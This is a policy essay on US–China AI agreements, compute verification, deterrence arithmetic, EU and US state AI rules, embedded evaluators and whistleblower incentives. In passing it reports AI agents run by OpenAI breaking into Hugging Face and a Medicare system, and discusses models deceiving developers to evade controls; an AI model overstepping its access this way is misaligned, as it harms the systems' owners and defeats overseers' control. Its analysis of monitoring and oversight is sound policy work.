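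Small changes in the numbers can also remove the temptation to cheat. If the chance of catastrophe when one country races alone were 34 per cent rather than 20, T would fall to 2.5 and secret cheating would be no better than complying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a dispute that is mainly about whether states face this temptation. Katzke, Futerman and Young see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will, so monitoring only has to reassure each state that the other is complying. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating pays even against a rival that complies, so monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which problem they face.

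Gan acknowledges that counting a follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader is another strong assumption. But in his simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the highest level of AI first, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for example to attack or coerce the leader.

He also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms. If they mistook permitted work for cheating in 2 per cent of months, and each mistake restarted the race, a three-year pause that every party honoured would have a 52 per cent chance of collapsing early. The parties would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

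### Three designs for an agreement

Daley's proposal in War on the Rocks, published in August 2026, is the least demanding of three detailed designs. Its purpose is reciprocal warning, so both countries may keep developing AI as long as they declare their largest training runs and let monitors track them. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one, but Daley does not propose specific penalties.

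The AI Futures Project, an American group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published a far more ambitious design in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when systems have reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and developers may train models only in data centres open to audit. Companies must also publish their research so that nobody can hide a breakthrough.

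Plan A's main penalty for cheating is the destruction of chips. Each country keeps its newest computers where the other can reach them, so either can wreck the other's AI industry if it is willing to lose its own. A country that broke the deal would lose the hardware it needed to profit from cheating.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training an existing model with more than 10²³. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly three times the first limit. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

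The threshold is 16 chips, far below the 145,000 in the earlier example of a large run, because registering only the giant sites would leave many places to break the limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need about a month.

| | Daley's warning regime | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What monitors must see** | Training runs above a threshold | Chips, their use and AI research | Small clusters, their use and banned research |
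| **Who looks** | A joint secretariat, using companies' records | Inspectors from both countries, with research open to everyone | Inspectors working for the coalition |
| **What follows a breach** | Consequences that the countries choose in advance | Possible destruction of both countries' AI chips | Steps from trade restrictions up to force as a last resort |

Daley's regime needs less information than the other two designs, but it would also prevent less. Even if its monitors could confirm that a country was training a dangerous model, they would have no right to object. The other two designs extend to research, which is much harder to observe than a building full of chips. A researcher can test an idea on a few unregistered chips or work it out on paper.

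Even with perfect transparency, countries can disagree about whether what they detect is forbidden, as an episode in Plan A illustrates. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Because its research is public, other countries notice at once. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators find it frightening, and the two presidents argue until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such a disagreement except threats. One of Plan A's creators replied that a better procedure would be welcome, but that openness with improvised bargaining is still better than the present situation.

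### Six ways to check, and how many exist

Mauricio Baker and colleagues look for ways to check large-scale AI work without exposing its secrets in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, which could produce a signed record of the software the chips ran. Two more use separate devices beside the chips, such as taps that copy network traffic and sensors that measure power. The other three rely on people, through methods such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

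Several layers of monitoring help because a cheater has to evade all of them. Suppose there are six, three technical and three that rely on people, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a forbidden run. The chance that at least one exposes it is 88 per cent. But the technical layers work only if the monitors know where the chips are. If a state uses an undeclared data centre, only the other three layers remain, and the chance falls to 66 per cent. Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the six will wrongly flag an honest site.

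The layers that rely on people are the most familiar. Regulators already reward informants and weapons inspectors interview scientists, though no such arrangement covers Chinese and American AI laboratories. The technical layers exist only in part. Nvidia sells chips that can certify which software they are running, but it designed this feature mainly to protect customers' data from whoever operates the computers. A government that owns the chips can open them in its own workshop, with no limit on time or money. Network taps are ordinary equipment, but nobody has worked out how to use copied traffic to prove what a large cluster computed. Outside power sensors have recognised training in experiments on single chips. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

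Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. The inspected country may fear that a sensor contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspecting country may fear that its rival has altered the readings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, covers secure enclosures for AI hardware and ways for both sides to verify a device's hardware and code. Such methods would reduce the fear of tampering at declared sites, but they can't reveal undeclared ones.

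### Whether a cheater could stay hidden

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the strongest sceptical case. It argues that inspectors can verify limits on nuclear weapons, but AGI development happens inside commercial clouds, where it is extremely difficult to monitor or respond to. It adds that a thief can compress a finished model, carry it away and train it further.

The objection is weaker against an agreement than against a state that relies on its own spies. Under any of the three designs, cloud companies would have to keep records and inspectors could enter the data centres. Inspectors wouldn't need to catch everyone, since a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat is enough in Gan's example. But this answers the objection only for new training that needs a lot of computing power. Once someone has copied a dangerous model, checking data centres for large training runs won't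 recover it, and running the copy may take too few chips to be noticed.

More efficient algorithms would cause the same difficulty. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued for keeping AI research secret while Chinese and American researchers worked in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if these researchers discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could run it secretly. The agreement would survive only if each government feared the result enough to hold back without being able to check on the other, which requires far more shared fear than signing the agreement does.

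Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms so that progress comes mainly from computing power, which inspectors can count. This makes a low-cost discovery more dangerous, because data centres all over the world would be ready to use it. A contributor to the scenario would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Gan's calculation also supports some limit on chips. A country that expands its computing power during a pause can catch up faster, so preventing that expansion makes the response window shrink more slowly.

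### What inspectors would learn

Gan leaves out Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. His 27m covers only money and other resources, so a government worried about espionage would accept less monitoring than he calculates, and the agreement would fail sooner.

Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls "filterability". The system itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't know. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is a matter of conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for advanced AI chips against another state's intelligence services.

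Monitors may learn a surprising amount from even narrow reports if they collect them for years. A series of statements that a cluster stayed below its limit could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, it might show when the next model is due. A country has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records using better AI in the future. Better analysis therefore makes it easier to detect cheating, but it also makes accepting inspection more dangerous.

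Plan A shows how much access a stricter design might involve. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says governments could read the contents of most AI use through optical taps in the data centres. The plan would guarantee that users' requests are not stored, but this guarantee would cover only computers equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. It would allow a million times as much computing without that protection. If most business and politics runs on AI by then, the taps would give governments extraordinary power to conduct surveillance. A creator of Plan A replied that the plan would still work with far more private use. That would help individuals, but each government would still have to let its main rival inspect computers that ran much of its economy.

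Sytsma and Moon recommend investing in technology that can show compliance without exposing sensitive information. This is probably the most useful technical work for an agreement, since it makes inspection less risky for honest states without making cheating harder to detect. It won't persuade a government to hold back if that government expects to win the race.

### Why the leader would join

Daley concedes that the leading country may prefer to keep its lead. He thinks his proposed regime is plausible only if both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent.

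The critique of Plan A raises the reverse of this objection. Plan A predicts that China will want a deal because it is falling behind. The critic estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead in quality. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and may not believe that so short a gap could be fatal. The reply was that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want the deal. That is true, but both countries must want the deal at the same time, which may never happen if each is interested only when it is behind.

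A pause could appeal to a leader if it preserved the lead. Gan's example gives the countries equal shares of eventual control. If the leader instead expects four fifths of it, in a race or after a pause, and Gan's other numbers stay the same, the leader gets 3.6 from a mutual pause, 1.7 from an open race and 3.2 from secret cheating. It therefore has no reason to refuse a pause or to cheat. The follower is the more difficult partner because it gets only 1.4 from a pause and would still get 3.2 from successful cheating. Deterring it takes a 61 per cent chance of detection, and it would not pay its share of that much monitoring.

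*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a similar distinction between a frontrunner, which can pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. The leader could pay for more of the monitoring or promise the follower a larger share of the benefits. Either measure would reduce the leader's gain from a pause, but in this example the leader could give up some of that gain and still benefit.

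These numbers apply to a leader that sees catastrophe as a serious possibility. A leader has much less to gain from stopping if it thinks that its own system is safe and that racing would give it nearly all the control. Better detection can't persuade such a leader to stop, because it isn't worried that the follower will cheat.

### Whether an agreement still needs a threat

In Gan's model, the other country can respond to discovered cheating only by restarting its AI programme. This threat is credible because, once it discovers the cheating, that country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

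As long as both countries value the agreement, a cheater who brings back the open race loses the benefits of the pause. But Iklé complained that measures which merely restore the earlier situation leave a cheater nothing to lose, and his complaint applies when the agreement has little time left or little value, as in the bottom rows of the earlier table.

A further penalty can make up for weaker monitoring. If other countries imposed sanctions worth 1.3 on a cheater in Gan's original example, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 20 per cent. Monitors would need a response window of about 4 months rather than 6.9, and a follower would still be deterred from cheating two years into the pause. But the sanctions have to be credible, and the two powers most able to impose them would be the ones that had just started racing each other.

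Destroying computers is a much riskier penalty. The critique of Plan A compares it with nuclear deterrence, where both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch. For AI, the equivalent warning might come from a divided panel of experts who conclude that a dangerous project has probably begun. A government could also use the arrangement for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain from destroying both countries' supplies. Both sides would know this when deciding whether to sign.

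MIRI's draft keeps force as a last resort, so its most severe measures resemble MAIM. But the parties would also have a written limit, inspectors and a series of milder measures before anyone considered an attack. Sabotage is probably most tempting without such an arrangement. In a one-round model of the race in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

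An agreement therefore needs a threat behind it, but the threat of ending the agreement may be enough while both countries value it and AGI is some way off. Governments can act on that threat with weaker evidence than they would need for a bombing, because they can hold new talks if they are mistaken. Monitoring good enough to deter cheating makes an agreement possible only if both countries can also afford the monitoring, tolerate what it reveals and prefer the agreement to a race.

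### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since September

Existing diplomacy is far from any of these designs. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a series of talks that the U.S. government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected a meeting by November.

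The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned no limit on training and no inspections. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

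Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that major military operations should always involve a human decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account from the Xinhua news agency, in which Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

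Violations of the Shenzhen understanding would be very hard to detect. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They also have yet to define a major operation or how much a person must do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds may leave the same record as one who studies it for an hour. The understanding is mostly valuable as evidence of both leaders' attitudes.

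The incident channel could be more useful. If a Chinese company had been running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a prompt message from Beijing might have prevented a crisis. But a government has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to share. This is one case of Sytsma and Moon's argument that domestic oversight has to come before international agreements.

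Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent expects the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

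## Fines, audits and resident evaluators

Washington and Beijing can share through the incident channel only what each learns from its own companies. A government can punish those companies after they break a rule, and it can also impose duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as registering a large model, admitting auditors or reporting incidents.

Punishment costs law-abiding companies little, but it works only if someone is likely to discover the breach. Duties such as yearly audits create evidence, and a regulator can easily tell when a company has ignored them, though every company has to spend something to comply. If skipping a yearly audit saves a company €2 million and the regulator notices a missing audit 95 per cent of the time, a fine above about €2.1 million is enough to deter. If outsiders discovered only one breach in five, the fine would have to be more than five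 times the gain. A company can still file a false report, but several employees may have to lie in writing, and any of them could later become a witness.

### Europe's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act uses both methods for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times what DeepSeek used for V3, falls into this category. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

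The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It usually starts by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

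The legal text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines for developers that break the Act's rules, withhold or misstate information, ignore a request for corrective measures, or refuse access to a model for evaluation. A refusal is easy to prove, even if the regulator can't yet show what the company was hiding. Regulators routinely punish companies for refusing transparency, though Abecassis thought that punishing another state for it would be unprecedented.

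The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. By Becker's condition, that fine deters a breach worth €150 million only if the chance of sanction is above 25 per cent. It would not deter a breach worth €2 billion even if it were certain. The actual fine may be well below the maximum, because the Commission has to keep it proportionate. If it were €200 million, the chance of sanction would have to be above 75 per cent to deter the smaller breach.

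The threat of losing the European market can be a much stronger deterrent. If exclusion would cost the same company €5 billion, the maximum fine would bring the total to €5.6 billion, and a chance of sanction above 36 per cent would deter a breach worth €2 billion. The Commission might hesitate to exclude the company, since that would also hurt European businesses that relied on the model. The threat is also weak if the company uses the model only for its own research and never intended to sell it in Europe.

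It is unclear how far the Act covers such models. Legal experts dispute whether it applies to the summer's intrusions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Act exempts some testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents but her officials still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas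 volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. OpenAI's framework is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the procedures it describes, but the document cannot show whether staff followed them. Developers also send state officials confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, which matters because a dangerous model may never go on sale.

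Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack may therefore not have required a report.

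New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A new state office will track the large developers. Outsiders will know sooner whom to question, but they will still depend mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

Illinois' SB 315 addresses that weakness by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who can read internal records can check whether the company did what it promised in its published framework. But a company could start and finish a six-month project between two audits.

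California's fines under the Act are at most $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. The reports could matter more than the fines, since prosecutors can use them as evidence in cases under stronger laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

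*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, but a court may count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far higher. The other remedies are a greater threat to OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes in how the company operates and to make it surrender any profits from the practices he objects to. Surrendering those profits would, in Becker's terms, take away the gain. Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations, so part of his case concerns evidence he doesn't have.

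Federal law requires much less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating the AI industry, can demand documents but generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually seeks a settlement and can then fine the company for violating it. Facebook accepted such a settlement over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Between those years, the outside auditor required by the settlement reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working.

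Bills in Congress would go further. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to give the Department of Commerce periodic assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could materially speed up AI research. This comes closer than the state laws to the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues want around automated research, and it would give officials evidence that satellites can't collect.

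### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. On 29 September both companies joined other leading American developers in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no fine for ignoring it. A company that breaks its promise could still face legal consequences if a court finds that the promise misled the public, and Bonta already argues that OpenAI's earlier assurances about safety were deceptive. Companies may also respond to that legal risk by promising less.

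Evaluators inside a company can examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers and sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the timing of the attack supports it, since one of the models behind OpenAI's agents was still unreleased.

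Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover.

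Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, although it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators who say embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

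METR had already begun a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published the results on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

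Inside access revealed estimates that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had obscured. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If people with this much access can't tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold for automated research, a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to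 do better.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with narrower access than Altman had promised. It chose four organisations:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
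| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

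Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The right is worth having because readers can at least tell when a result depended on evidence the evaluators never saw.

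The larger problem is that the companies choose the evaluators and can decline to renew their access. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Measuring chimney emissions is easier than judging an AI model, so the same reform might do less for AI audits. But having a regulator assign the evaluators and paying them from an industry levy would cost little.

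### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, or tell a regulator what the evaluator has missed. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

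Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking up. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An evaluator can't easily detect this effect, because employees who decide to say nothing leave no record of that decision.

California's Act bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the Act doesn't list private evaluators such as METR or Apollo among the protected recipients, and it doesn't cover many employees whose work is unrelated to safety. The EU's whistleblower rules cover a wider range of workers, and the AI Office has opened its own reporting tool.

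Protection after dismissal may not be enough to persuade employees to come forward if they expect to lose valuable shares and their careers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission protects and pays whistleblowers, but California's Act offers no reward. Payment would give employees a stronger reason to come forward, but it would probably also bring more weak or mistaken accusations, which someone would have to check before imposing a penalty.

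### Why a developer might avoid looking

A company that reveals its own violations may be worse off than one that never checks. Reporting duties help, but their deadlines depend on what the company knows. California gives companies 15 days after they discover an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has happened. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware that their model was involved. If such a rule had applied to the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have broken it by taking about 29 days to report what it had found, but the 55 days before the discovery would not have counted.

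A regulator can narrow this gap by requiring companies to keep logs and search them at set intervals, and by penalising them for anything a reasonable search would have found. It can also set lower penalties for violations that companies report themselves. If the penalty for concealing an intrusion is 300 and outsiders discover one in five, a company that stays silent can expect to pay 60 on average, so the penalty for reporting must be below 60 to encourage companies to report. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a lower penalty for self-reporting need not weaken deterrence, because the offender expects to pay about the same either way.

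The discount has to be larger if the company does not yet know whether an intrusion has happened. Suppose a search costs 10 and has an even chance of finding an intrusion. With a penalty of 55 for reporting, the search would save the company 5 if it found something, or 2.5 on average. That is less than the search costs, so the company would rather not look. It has a reason to look only if the penalty for reporting is below 40. But with a lower penalty, it expects to pay less for each intrusion and has less reason to prevent one.

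Outside access makes this trade-off easier. If resident evaluators raised the chance of discovering a concealed intrusion from one in five to one in two, staying silent would cost the company 150 on average. The penalty for reporting could then be as high as 130 before the company lost its financial reason to look for intrusions. Both calculations assume that the law punishes a company that never looked as harshly as one that hid what it knew.

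The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered this kind of discount since 1995. If a company discovers a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The discount doesn't cover repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm or violations the agency had already found.

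In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Inspectors may have chosen facilities that had more to confess, so the inspections were not necessarily the cause. But the finding fits the arithmetic, since a discount is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

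Aviation has gone further in separating reports from punishment. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report unintentional violations to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the aviation regulator learns of the violation in another way. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust an earlier one run by the regulator, which could take away their licences. AI companies might likewise tell a separate body about near misses that they would hide from a prosecutor. But they may have less reason to report than pilots do, since most of the harm from a company's silence may fall on other people, while a pilot who conceals a dangerous fault may be on board the next time it occurs.
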